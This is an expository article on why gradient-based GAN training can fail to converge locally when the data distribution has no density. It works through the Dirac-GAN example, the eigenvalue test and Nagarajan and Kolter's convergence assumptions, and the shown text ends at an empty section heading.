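# Local convergence failure of GAN training when the data distribution has no density

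## GAN training, distributions without a density, and the test for local convergence

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce new examples resembling a given set of data, most often images. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator gives every sample, real or generated, a score. Training adjusts the discriminator so that its scores separate generated samples from real ones, and adjusts the generator so that its samples become harder to separate. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and it soon became one of the main ways of generating images. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how diffusion models later improved on its results.

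GANs have a reputation for unstable training, partly for mathematical reasons. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that, under a list of conditions, small gradient steps converge to a correct solution if they start close enough to it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that convergence can fail without one of these conditions, which is roughly that the data have a probability density. The steps can then circle the solution forever or spiral away from it, however close they start.

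### The game and its objective

Let θ stand for the parameters of the generator G and ψ for those of the discriminator D. The generator maps noise z, drawn from something simple such as a Gaussian, to a sample G(z), and the discriminator maps any sample to a real number. In the notation of Mescheder and colleagues, the training objective is

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))],

where the first average runs over the noise and the second over real data x. Training moves θ to lower L and ψ to raise it. The standard choice f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)) gives the loss of the 2014 paper. This f increases with t, and at zero it has slope f′(0) = 1/2 and second derivative f″(0) = −1/4.

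Because f is an increasing function, the discriminator raises L by scoring generated samples high and real samples low. Much of the literature uses the opposite convention. Nagarajan and Kolter put the minus sign on the generated samples, and Shirvani treats D as the probability that a sample is real. Replacing D by −D converts one convention to the other without changing any statement about convergence.

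A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ*, ψ*) at which neither player can improve its result by changing only its own parameters. If both networks could represent any function, the only such outcome would be one in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator scores every data point zero. Actual networks have limited capacity, so the existence of a θ that reproduces the data distribution exactly is an assumption, usually called the realizable case. Because gradient methods use only slopes, an equilibrium for the purposes of local convergence is a point where the generator reproduces the data distribution and both players' gradients are zero.

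In simultaneous gradient descent both players update at once, with learning rate h:

θ → θ − h ∇θL(θ, ψ),  ψ → ψ + h ∇ψL(θ, ψ).

Stacking the two directions gives the gradient vector field v = (−∇θL, ∇ψL), and one training step adds h·v to the parameters. Alternating gradient descent instead updates one network first, then computes the other's gradient using the updated parameters. The original GAN algorithm alternates, taking several discriminator steps for each generator step.

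The 2014 paper contains a convergence argument, but Nagarajan and Kolter point out that it is far from practice. It assumes that training updates whole functions instead of parameters, that the discriminator is trained to its optimum before each generator update, and that the objective is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. Even when both networks are linear, L can be concave in the generator's parameters arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Minimising a concave function normally leads away from the starting point, so it was not obvious that GAN training should be stable anywhere.

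### Distributions with and without a density

A probability distribution is absolutely continuous if every set of zero volume has zero probability. This is equivalent to having a density, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability 1.

A Gaussian on the real line is absolutely continuous. Its density is the bell curve, each single point has probability zero, and its support is the whole line. A point mass at 0 has no density, because it puts probability 1 on a set of zero length, and the integral of any function over such a set is zero. Its support is the single point 0.

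The uniform distribution on a line segment in the plane has a density along the segment, but it has none in the plane because a segment has no area. If we thicken a segment of length 1 into a strip of height ε, the density inside the strip is 1/ε, which grows without limit as the strip narrows. More generally, a distribution has no density if its support has a lower dimension than the space around it.

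Most generators produce distributions of this last kind by construction. With one noise variable and two output coordinates, G traces a curve in the plane, whatever its weights. In general, a smooth map from k dimensions into n > k dimensions has an image of zero volume. (Some continuous curves fill a square, but they are too rough for a network made of the usual layers to produce.) One version of BigGAN, a large image generator, maps 128 noise entries to images of 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, so its samples for any one class occupy a set of at most 128 dimensions.

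In the realizable case, the data distribution equals the generator's distribution for some θ. If the generator has fewer noise dimensions than outputs, its distribution has no density, so the data distribution has none either. Assuming both realizability and absolute continuity therefore requires at least as many noise dimensions as outputs, which for images are the pixel values.

### How low-dimensional are images?

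The manifold hypothesis is the belief that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) repeat two common reasons for it in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Small changes of brightness or contrast connect each image to many similar ones, and randomly chosen pixels almost never form a picture. The second reason proves less than it seems to, because a set can fill only a tiny fraction of pixel space and still have positive volume.

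Pope and colleagues also tried to estimate the dimension. On a d-dimensional set, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given image grows like r to the power d, so they could estimate d from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 150,528 values per image, they obtained between 26 and 43. They obtained 13 to 26 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. *MGPO* (2026), a paper on compressing training sets, assumes the ImageNet range.

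The nearest-neighbour estimate of the data's dimension is probably too low. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Very close to the data surface, the model removes noise in a direction perpendicular to the surface, so counting the perpendicular directions and subtracting them from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface. On artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, their method returned 100 and 98, while the nearest-neighbour method returned 34 to 40. On MNIST, they found 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, against 13 to 14 from nearest neighbours. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), estimates for the digit 1 alone ranged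 from about 8 to about 85 across eight methods.

Diffusion models have not settled the intrinsic dimension of real photographs. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) tested several estimators on artificial surfaces of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions bent into a 3,072-dimensional space. A leading diffusion-based method was wrong by 1,241 dimensions on average. Osada's own method, which counts the directions in which the logarithm of the density is nearly flat, was wrong by about 5. The true dimension is unknown for real photographs, and Osada concedes that it is unclear whether the trained model has the correct curvature on them.

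The most serious challenge to the simple picture comes from Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a model that assigns a probability density to greyscale ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels (4,096 dimensions), and measured how many directions of variation surround each image at a given noise level. Images of a small object on a blank background had few such directions, while densely textured images had nearly all 4,096, even at fairly large noise levels. They estimate that natural images fill about 10 to the power −4,700 of the space of possible images, a very small but nonzero fraction.

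This is evidence against one thin surface of fixed dimension, but it cannot show that images have a density. The model has a positive density everywhere by design, so its dimension count must climb to 4,096 as the noise shrinks, and Guth and colleagues note that the rounding of pixel values also limits the resolution. A formula from Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, makes the dependence on scale concrete. Suppose the data lie around a d-dimensional surface in n dimensions with a Gaussian thickness s. A dimension estimate based on denoising at noise level σ then comes out at no less than

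d + (n − d) · s²/(σ² + s²).

With d = 40, n = 4,096 and a thickness s equal to the noise level, the apparent dimension is already 2,068. The same data would look like a surface of about 40 dimensions at noise levels far above s.

The claim that the distribution of photographs has no density remains unproven. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that many images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and this is mostly enough for the argument about GANs. The part of the argument about the generator requires no measurements. A finite training set is a collection of point masses, so it has no density, whatever distribution it came from. A density concentrated near a thin set also causes a separate difficulty involving the learning rate.

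### The eigenvalue test

Training is locally convergent if every start close enough to an equilibrium leads to it, or to the set of equivalent equilibria around it. To check this, replace the vector field near the equilibrium by its linear approximation. If δ is a small deviation of the parameters (θ, ψ), then v ≈ Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of v at the equilibrium:

J = ( −L_θθ  −L_θψ ; L_ψθ  L_ψψ ),

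with subscripts for second derivatives and a semicolon between the rows. The off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs because one player descends and the other ascends. In the training of a single network, J is minus a symmetric matrix of second derivatives and all its eigenvalues are real, so small deviations do not rotate. In a game the eigenvalues can be complex, and an imaginary part means rotation.

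With infinitely small steps, the parameters' deviation δ from equilibrium follows the differential equation dδ/dt = Jδ. A deviation along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue μ evolves as exp(μt), so its size changes as exp(Re(μ)·t).

- If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small deviations die out exponentially. The linearisation theorem, on which Nagarajan and Kolter rely, carries this over from the linear approximation to the true dynamics.
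- If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, almost every nearby start moves away.
- If the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, the linear test is undecided, because the terms it leaves out determine the outcome.

When the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all purely imaginary, they don't determine whether the system converges locally. For example, suppose a point rotates at constant speed around the origin at distance r. If r stays constant, the point circles forever. If dr/dt = −r³, it converges to the origin at the rate 1/√t, and if dr/dt = r³, it moves away. All three systems have the same Jacobian at the origin. Zero eigenvalues can also leave convergence undecided, but they are harmless when their eigenvectors only point along a family of equally good equilibria.

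The shrinking effect of a negative real part is damping. How much of it training needs depends on the learning rate. A simultaneous step multiplies δ by the matrix I + hJ, whose eigenvalues are 1 + hμ, and deviations shrink when all of these lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane. The supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* derives the condition on h. Write μ = −a ± ib with a > 0. Then

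|1 + hμ|² = (1 − ha)² + h²b² = 1 − 2ha + h²(a² + b²).

This is below 1 exactly when h(a² + b²) < 2a, which gives

h < 2a/(a² + b²).

The bound on the learning rate h must hold for every eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue with the smallest bound sets the limit. With damping a = 0.01 and no rotation, any h below 200 works, but with rotation b = 1, h must stay below 0.02. Even at the best learning rate, near 0.01, halving the distance to the equilibrium then takes about 14,000 steps.

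With no damping, the eigenvalues are μ = ±ib, and |1 + hμ|² = 1 + h²b². This exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate h, so simultaneous gradient descent moves away from the equilibrium even though the continuous-time test is inconclusive. The matrix for alternating descent has an extra term of order h². Like simultaneous descent, alternating descent converges for small enough h when all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts.

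According to Mescheder and colleagues, if the data have a density concentrated along a thin set, the eigenvalues are very close to the imaginary axis. Training then converges in principle, but the learning rate it needs may be too small to use. The dispute over the exact dimension of images therefore matters less than it might.

### Other ways for training to fail

People who say that a GAN "did not converge" may mean any of three things. The eigenvalue test applies to only one of them, in which the parameters circle or diverge near a correct solution.

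Vanishing generator gradients are a separate problem that typically arises far from the solution. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient contains the factor f′(D(G(z))). If the discriminator separates the two distributions easily, it can score a generated sample at 10, say, where f′ is about 0.000045, and the generator hardly moves. At the equilibrium the score is 0 and the factor is 1/2, so a circling generator still receives a gradient, but one that keeps carrying it past the target. The usual remedy for vanishing gradients is to have the generator maximise E[f(−D(G(z)))] instead, which keeps the factor near 1 for that same sample. But Nagarajan and Kolter note that the Jacobian at the equilibrium is the same for both versions, so the remedy does not change the result of the eigenvalue test.

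Mode collapse means that the generator's samples cover only part of the data distribution, as when a network trained on all ten digits produces only ones. Shirvani describes how this can happen when the generator trains too long without a discriminator update, so that many noise inputs produce the same output. The parameters of a collapsed generator may have stopped changing. A generator can also fail to converge without collapsing, if its parameters keep circling close to the correct solution while it produces every kind of digit, each slightly wrong.

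## A one-parameter example that never converges

Mescheder and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a GAN small enough to solve by hand. Every real data point is 0, so the data distribution is a point mass. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs θ. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx, and its only parameter is the slope ψ. They named the example the Dirac-GAN, since "Dirac distribution" is another name for a point mass.

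The generator can represent the correct solution, θ = 0, exactly. Every batch of data is identical, so there is no sampling noise, and there are no hidden layers that could trap training in a poor solution. If gradient steps fail here, the cause must be the game between the generator and the discriminator.

### The equilibrium and its eigenvalues

Both averages in L run over a single value. The generated sample has the score ψθ and the real sample always has the score 0, so

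L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0).

The second term is a constant. By the chain rule, the derivative of L is ψf′(ψθ) with respect to θ and θf′(ψθ) with respect to ψ. The generator descends and the discriminator ascends, which gives the vector field

v(θ, ψ) = (−ψ f′(ψθ), θ f′(ψθ)).

For the standard loss, f′(t) = 1/(1 + exp(t)), which is positive for every t. So v is zero only where θ and ψ are both zero, and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because L equals 2f(0) whenever θ or ψ is zero, so neither player can gain by moving alone.

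Differentiating v once more gives the Jacobian

J = ( −ψ²f″  −f′ − ψθf″ ; f′ + ψθf″  θ²f″ ),

with f′ and f″ taken at ψθ. At the equilibrium every term containing θ or ψ drops out, which leaves

J = ( 0  −f′(0) ; f′(0)  0 ).

Its eigenvalues solve μ² + f′(0)² = 0, so they are purely imaginary: ±i f′(0), or ±i/2 for the standard loss. Damping would have to come from the diagonal entries, and both are zero. The lower right entry, which is the curvature of L in the discriminator's slope, is zero because the real and generated samples are both at 0, where the slope has no effect on the score.

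### The distance from the equilibrium stays constant

Purely imaginary eigenvalues leave the linear test undecided, so the question has to go to the full equations. With infinitely small steps, θ changes at the rate −ψf′(ψθ) and ψ at the rate θf′(ψθ). The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore changes at the rate

d/dt (θ² + ψ²) = 2θ · (−ψf′(ψθ)) + 2ψ · θf′(ψθ) = 0.

Because the two terms cancel exactly, the parameters move on a circle around (0, 0) whose radius is their starting distance from it. The same calculation holds for every starting point and every choice of f, so the Dirac-GAN converges neither locally nor globally in continuous time.

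The shape of f affects only the speed. The angle on the circle grows at the rate f′(ψθ), which is close to 1/2 near the equilibrium, so a small lap takes about 4π, or 12.6, units of time. A lap takes about 21 units at radius 2 and about 2,700 at radius 4. This delay is the vanishing gradient problem again, and it occurs where the generated sample has a high score. Someone watching the parameters on a large circle could easily mistake this slow stretch for convergence.

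Some newer losses, such as the relativistic pairing loss, produce the same circles. This loss scores each generated sample relative to a real one, with the objective E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]. For the Dirac-GAN, the objective is f(ψθ − 0), which differs from L only by the constant f(0). The vector field is therefore identical, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, and the same proof applies.

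### One lap, step by step

Suppose training starts with the generator at θ = 1 and a flat discriminator, ψ = 0. The flat discriminator gives the generator no gradient, but the discriminator's own gradient is θf′(0) = 1/2, so its slope begins to rise. Points to the right of 0 now have higher scores than the data. The generator moves left, toward lower scores and the target.

The slope keeps rising as long as θ is positive. When the generator reaches 0, the slope is 1, its highest value on the circle. The generator now reproduces the data perfectly, but its gradient still pushes it left with strength ψf′(0) = 1/2, so it overshoots.

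When the generator is on the target, the discriminator's gradient is θf′(0) = 0. Every slope then gives L the same value, 2f(0), so nothing moves the slope back to zero. The slope starts to fall only after the generator has passed the target, and it reaches zero when the generator is at θ = −1, the mirror image of the start. The slope then turns negative, and the generator moves back to the right and passes through the target again at full speed.

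A frictionless pendulum behaves similarly, moving fastest at its lowest point. Starting the generator on the target does not help unless the discriminator also starts flat (ψ = 0). From θ = 0 and ψ = 1, for example, training immediately moves the generator off the target.

Mescheder and colleagues regard this example as a model of what happens in larger GANs. If the data lie on a surface, the discriminator can slope perpendicular to it without changing the score of any real sample. A perfect generator then receives a gradient that pushes its samples off the surface, and the discriminator receives no gradient that would remove the slope.

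### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

Actual training takes steps of finite size. In the Dirac-GAN the vector field is always perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current parameters, so a simultaneous step goes along the tangent of the circle and ends outside it. If r is the distance before the step, the step has length h f′(ψθ) r, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the new distance:

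r_new² = r² · (1 + h² f′(ψθ)²).

The factor is above 1 for every positive learning rate and at every point except the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, with the standard loss and h = 0.1, it is 1.0025, so each step multiplies the distance by √1.0025, or about 1.00125. After 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 3.5 times. A lap around the equilibrium takes about 126 steps and adds 17% to the distance.

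Lowering the learning rate slows the spiral but cannot reverse it. With h = 0.01, a lap takes ten times as many steps and increases the distance by about 1.6%. Reducing h gradually during training also fails, because no positive value of h brings the parameters closer to the equilibrium. If h stays constant, the distance eventually exceeds every bound. This is because, while the distance is below any given bound, f′ stays above some positive number, so each step multiplies the distance by at least a fixed factor greater than 1.

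There is a tension here between the two results, since the continuous equations keep the distance constant and the steps that approximate them increase it. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, resolved it by deriving a second differential equation that follows the steps more closely, with an error of order h³ per step instead of h². Near an equilibrium this amounts to replacing the Jacobian J by J − (h/2)J². For the Dirac-GAN, J² is −f′(0)² times the identity matrix, so the eigenvalues become

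h f′(0)²/2 ± i f′(0).

The real part is now positive, and for h = 0.1 it is 0.0125. A thousand steps cover 100 units of time, so the distance from equilibrium should grow by a factor of exp(1.25), or about 3.5, which matches the direct calculation. Rosca and colleagues find that in zero-sum games generally, simultaneous steps act as if each player's loss contained an extra term that favours a larger gradient for the opponent. In the Dirac-GAN, the generator's gradient grows with |ψ| and the discriminator's grows with |θ|, so the extra terms push both parameters away from zero.

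### Alternating steps stay on a closed curve

Alternating descent updates θ first and then uses the new θ to update ψ. Write a = h f′(0). Near the equilibrium the two updates are

θ_new = θ − aψ,

ψ_new = ψ + aθ_new = aθ + (1 − a²)ψ.

The matrix of this combined step has determinant 1 and trace 2 − a², so its eigenvalues solve

λ² − (2 − a²)λ + 1 = 0.

The product of the two eigenvalues is 1. If a is below 2, they are complex conjugates, so each has absolute value exactly 1, and the deviations neither grow nor shrink in the linear approximation. For h = 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 0.99875 ± 0.04998i.

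The condition a < 2 means h < 4 with the standard loss. At h = 5 one eigenvalue is −4, and a typical deviation soon quadruples at every step. Extra discriminator steps, which the original GAN algorithm uses, add no damping. With n_g generator steps and n_d discriminator steps per round, Mescheder and colleagues obtain the same equation with a = √(n_g n_d) · h f′(0). Five discriminator steps per generator step therefore lower the limit on h from 4 to about 1.8, and the eigenvalues still lie on the unit circle below that limit.

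The linear approximation becomes exact for the loss f(t) = t, which Wasserstein GANs use. The game is then L = θψ plus a constant, the simplest example of a bilinear game, and a equals h. Substituting the two updates shows that

θ² − aθψ + ψ²

has the same value after each round as before it. For a < 2 this equation describes an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the parameters can neither escape nor approach. The ellipse is nearly a circle when a is small. At a = 0.05 it is 2.5% longer than it is wide.

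Gidel, Berard and colleagues proved in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) that simultaneous steps in this game diverge geometrically, while alternating steps stay bounded without converging. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to bilinear games with many parameters, using a conserved quantity like the one above, and gives a lower bound on the distance from the equilibrium. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) relates this to symplectic integrators, numerical methods that physicists use to compute orbits over long periods because the energy does not drift.

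The evidence for non-convergence is weaker for the standard loss. Eigenvalues on the unit circle rule out exponential convergence, but the terms omitted from the linear approximation could still make the parameters converge slowly. Mescheder and colleagues consider this very unlikely because the continuous system does not converge either. In their simulations, alternating descent ran in stable cycles with no sign of convergence, but they did not prove that it never converges.

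### The non-saturating loss converges, very slowly

The omitted terms do matter when the generator uses the non-saturating loss, the usual remedy for vanishing gradients. Huang and colleagues note that StyleGAN, a well-known family of image generators, uses this loss with a gradient penalty.

In the Dirac-GAN the generator now maximises f(−ψθ), and the vector field becomes

v(θ, ψ) = (−ψ f′(−ψθ), θ f′(ψθ)).

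As in other GANs, this loss leaves the Jacobian at the equilibrium unchanged, so the eigenvalues are still ±i f′(0). Away from the equilibrium f′(−ψθ) and f′(ψθ) differ, and the cancellation that kept the distance constant is no longer complete:

d/dt (θ² + ψ²) = 2ψθ · (f′(ψθ) − f′(−ψθ)).

If f is concave, its slope f′ decreases, so the bracket never has the same sign as ψθ and the distance never grows. For the standard loss, the right-hand side equals −2ψθ · tanh(ψθ/2), which is negative except when θ or ψ is zero, so the parameters spiral inwards.

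The pull is weak near the equilibrium, where the right-hand side is approximately −(ψθ)². Averaged over a lap, (ψθ)² is r⁴/8, so r² falls at the rate r⁴/8 and the distance itself obeys

dr/dt ≈ −r³/16.

This has the same form as the earlier example of a rotating point with dr/dt = −r³. The solution is

1/r² ≈ 1/r₀² + t/8,

where r₀ is the starting distance. After a long time r is about √(8/t), so the distance shrinks like 1/√t. Mescheder and colleagues call this rate logarithmic, but it is a power of t, and the usual term is sublinear. Going from a distance of 1 to 0.1 takes about 800 units of time, or 63 laps. Going on to 0.01 takes about 80,000. Each further factor of ten costs a hundred times as much, whereas exponential convergence would need the same additional time for each.

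Finite steps can undo this convergence. The eigenvalues of a simultaneous descent step are still 1 ± ih f′(0), which lie outside the unit circle, so parameters very close to the equilibrium move away from it. This outward drift raises r² at the rate hr²/4, while the inward pull lowers it at the rate r⁴/8. The two rates balance at r² = 2h, so for small learning rates simultaneous descent should settle into a loop of radius about √(2h), which is 0.45 for h = 0.1 and 0.14 for h = 0.01. Alternating descent has no outward drift in the linear approximation, so with a small enough learning rate the inward pull should bring the parameters to the equilibrium at the same sublinear rate.

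Rosca and colleagues trained full-sized networks on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent. They found that alternating updates clearly outperformed simultaneous ones with the original generator loss, but that the choice made little difference with the non-saturating loss. This is consistent with the Dirac-GAN, where the non-saturating loss opposes the outward drift of simultaneous steps, but networks with millions of parameters differ from it in too many ways for the agreement to count as confirmation.

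### Is a linear discriminator too weak?

A more powerful discriminator would not necessarily make the example converge. Goodfellow's original analysis assumes a discriminator that can represent any function. Training such a discriminator to its optimum turns L into 2·JS − 2 log 2, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and the generated distribution. JS is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap. Two point masses at different places do not overlap, so in the Dirac-GAN JS is log 2 whenever θ ≠ 0.

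The linear discriminator gives nearly the same answer. If θ ≠ 0, then as ψ grows without limit in the direction that makes ψθ positive, f(ψθ) rises towards 0 and L rises towards f(0) = −log 2. If θ = 0, then L is −2 log 2 for every slope. In both cases the best value is JS − 2 log 2. As Mescheder and colleagues remark, restricting the discriminator to straight lines through the origin therefore changes only a constant factor.

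Even that factor disappears if we add a constant to the discriminator, D(x) = ψx + b. A straight line can take any two values at two different points, and the real and the generated sample occupy only two points. This discriminator is thus exactly as powerful as one that can represent every function. The objective becomes

L = f(ψθ + b) + f(−b),

and the rates of change of θ and ψ are −ψf′(ψθ + b) and θf′(ψθ + b). They still contain the same factor f′, so θ² + ψ² stays constant in continuous time, whatever b does in the meantime.

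Training also fails to converge in higher dimensions. Let the data be a point mass at the origin of an n-dimensional space, let θ and ψ be vectors, and let the discriminator be the inner product ψ·x. Then |θ|² + |ψ|² is constant by the same calculation, and the Jacobian has eigenvalues ±i f′(0), each with multiplicity n.

The reply to the objection applies only to the best discriminator for a given generator, which gradient training never computes. In the Dirac-GAN with θ ≠ 0, there is no best slope, since a steeper one is always better. Giving the discriminator a higher learning rate, so that it follows the generator more closely, does not make the example converge. Convergence depends on how the discriminator's scores vary around the data as its parameters change, and this can differ between discriminators of equal power. On the same point mass, training with some nonlinear discriminators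 converges without any penalty.

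## What the general convergence theorem needs and how low-dimensional data break it

One assumption of Nagarajan and Kolter's convergence theorem concerns the supports of the data and of nearby generators. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption, so it does not contradict the theorem.

### The theorem and its four assumptions

Nagarajan and Kolter analyse simultaneous updates with infinitely small steps, for networks with any number of parameters. They make four assumptions.

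1. At the equilibrium the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator gives every point of the data's support the score zero. There are no false equilibria nearby, where training would stop although the generator is wrong.
2. The loss function satisfies f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0. The standard loss does, with 1/2 and −1/4. The Wasserstein loss f(t) = t does not, because its second derivative is zero.
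3. Two functions have no misleadingly flat directions at the equilibrium. One is the average of D(x)² over the data, which measures how far the discriminator is from scoring all real data zero. The other measures how strongly a wrong generator disturbs the equilibrium discriminator. It is the squared length of the difference between the average of ∇ψD over real samples and its average over generated ones. In every direction of the parameters, each function must either curve upwards or stay exactly constant.
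4. All generators with parameters close enough to the equilibrium have the same support as the data.

The third assumption allows for the redundancy of neural networks. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it often leaves the network's output unchanged, so correct solutions usually come in families. The assumption permits functions that stay constant along such a family. It excludes functions like ψ⁴, whose second derivative is zero at its minimum, ψ = 0, because the eigenvalue test uses only second derivatives of the objective.

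Under these four assumptions, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges exponentially to it or to an equivalent equilibrium nearby.

The fourth assumption holds whenever the data and all nearby generators have densities that are positive everywhere. For example, a Gaussian with a slightly wrong mean still has the whole space as its support. Low-dimensional data usually violate the assumption, since moving a distribution on a curve slightly sideways changes its support. The Dirac-GAN violates only this assumption, because its data lie at 0 and any other θ puts the generator's support somewhere else.

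### Where the damping comes from

Two matrices determine the Jacobian at the equilibrium. Both contain ∇ψD(x), the vector that describes how the score of a point x changes with each discriminator parameter:

K_DD = E[∇ψD(x) ∇ψD(x)ᵀ], averaged over the data,

K_DG = ∂/∂θ E[∇ψD(G(z))], averaged over the noise.

K_DD measures how much changes to the discriminator affect the scores of real samples. K_DG describes how changes to the generator affect the discriminator's gradient. With θ listed before ψ, the Jacobian is

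J = ( 0  −f′(0) K_DGᵀ ; f′(0) K_DG  2f″(0) K_DD ).

(Mescheder and colleagues include the factors f′(0) and 2f″(0) in their definitions of the two matrices.)

The upper left block is the curvature of L in the generator's parameters. It is zero because the equilibrium discriminator outputs zero on the samples of every nearby generator, so changing the generator alone leaves L unchanged. The two off-diagonal blocks make each player's update depend on the other's deviation from equilibrium, which causes the rotation. Damping can therefore come only from the lower right block.

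The factor 2 in that block comes from adding equal contributions from real and generated samples, which have the same distribution at the equilibrium. K_DD is therefore an average over the data alone. Points next to the data contribute nothing to it, even though the generator produces such points as soon as its parameters move slightly away from the equilibrium.

The effect on training is easiest to see from the distance to the equilibrium, which stays constant in the Dirac-GAN. Let δθ and δψ be small deviations of the two players. In the linear approximation, the off-diagonal terms cancel as they did there, and what remains is

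d/dt (|δθ|² + |δψ|²) = 4f″(0) · δψᵀ K_DD δψ.

Near the equilibrium D(x) is approximately δψ·∇ψD(x), so δψᵀ K_DD δψ is the average of D(x)² over the data. For the standard loss 4f″(0) is −1, which gives

d/dt (|δθ|² + |δψ|²) ≈ −E[D(x)²].

Training approaches the equilibrium only while the discriminator gives real data scores other than zero. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator gives the single real data point a score of zero whatever its slope, so the distance to the equilibrium cannot shrink.

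The discriminator's damping can also correct the generator, which has no damping of its own. Suppose that K_DD has no zero eigenvalues and that every change to the generator affects the discriminator's gradient. An undamped oscillation would have to keep all real scores at zero, which would keep δψ at zero too. But a generator with an error δθ pushes the discriminator with strength f′(0) K_DG δθ, which is not zero, so δψ cannot stay at zero. The generator's error keeps disturbing the discriminator, whose damping then reduces the errors of both. Nagarajan and Kolter give a proof along these lines and another based on eigenvalues.

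Their eigenvalue bounds also show how fast this happens. Every eigenvalue with a nonzero imaginary part has a real part of at most f″(0) times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K_DD. For the standard loss, f″(0) = −1/4, so the damping is at least a quarter of that eigenvalue. The bound for real eigenvalues also depends on K_DG, because training slowly corrects generator errors that the discriminator barely detects.

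### A moving support does not always prevent convergence

One of Nagarajan and Kolter's own examples violates the fourth assumption and converges anyway. The data are uniform on the interval [−1, 1]. The generator multiplies uniform noise from the same interval by its parameter, G(z) = θz, and the discriminator is D(x) = wx². The equilibrium is θ = 1 and w = 0. (The mirror image θ = −1 is an equally good solution.)

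Both matrices are single numbers here. Since ∇ψD(x) is x²,

K_DD = E[x⁴] = 1/5,

K_DG = d/dθ E[θ²z²] = 2θ/3 = 2/3 at the equilibrium.

With the standard loss the Jacobian is

J = ( 0  −1/3 ; 1/3  −1/10 ),

and its eigenvalues solve μ² + μ/10 + 1/9 = 0, which gives about −0.05 ± 0.33i. The parameters spiral inwards. Each turn takes about 19 units of time and reduces the distance from the equilibrium by a factor of about 2.6. Nagarajan and Kolter do not print these eigenvalues, but their plot of the training paths shows convergence. Simultaneous descent converges locally for any learning rate below 0.9.

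The generator's support, [−θ, θ], changes with θ, so the fourth assumption fails. Training still converges, so the assumption is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter replace it with a weaker condition that covers this example. The supports of nearby generators may differ from the data's support, but the discriminator has to satisfy two requirements:

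- The equilibrium discriminator scores zero on the supports of all nearby generators, and not only on the data.
- Any small change to the discriminator that keeps all real scores at zero also keeps the scores of nearby generators' samples at zero, and the reverse holds too.

The discriminator wx² satisfies both. At w = 0 it is zero everywhere, and any other w gives nonzero scores to real and generated samples. The same is true of other polynomials, since a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

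Nagarajan and Kolter also mention the linear discriminator ψx for these data. It satisfies the weaker condition, but it cannot distinguish intervals of different widths, because the average of x is zero for every θ. Every θ is therefore an equilibrium with ψ = 0, and training that starts near the correct width may settle at a slightly wrong one. The condition on supports cannot replace the first assumption, which rules out such false equilibria.

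The Dirac-GAN violates the second requirement. The score at the data point 0 is zero for every slope ψ, but the score at a different point θ is zero only when ψ = 0. Earlier versions of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper omitted this requirement. Lars Mescheder pointed out the omission and supplied the point-mass example, which became the Dirac-GAN of the 2018 paper.

Mescheder and colleagues consider the weaker condition hard to meet in practice without prior knowledge of the data's support. If the data lie on an unknown surface, the discriminator family would have to exclude every function that is zero on the surface but nonzero just beside it. Flexible networks are useful partly because they can represent such functions.

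A generator may also be unable to match the support of the data. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) considers data at the two points −2 and 2. A continuous generator fed with Gaussian noise has a connected support, so if it reaches both points it must also produce samples between them. The paper concludes that the equilibrium may then not be locally convergent, and that in practice the generator's support keeps oscillating near the data. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow from the theorem, because a GAN that fails a sufficient condition can still converge, as the one in the interval example does.

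Nagarajan and Kolter have a partial result for generators that cannot reproduce the data. It requires a discriminator that is linear in its parameters, D(x) = ψ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the sample x. At an equilibrium, each feature has the same average over real and generated samples. Training converges locally under the remaining assumptions, but the generator may be wrong in any respect that the features do not measure.

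### Why a density matters

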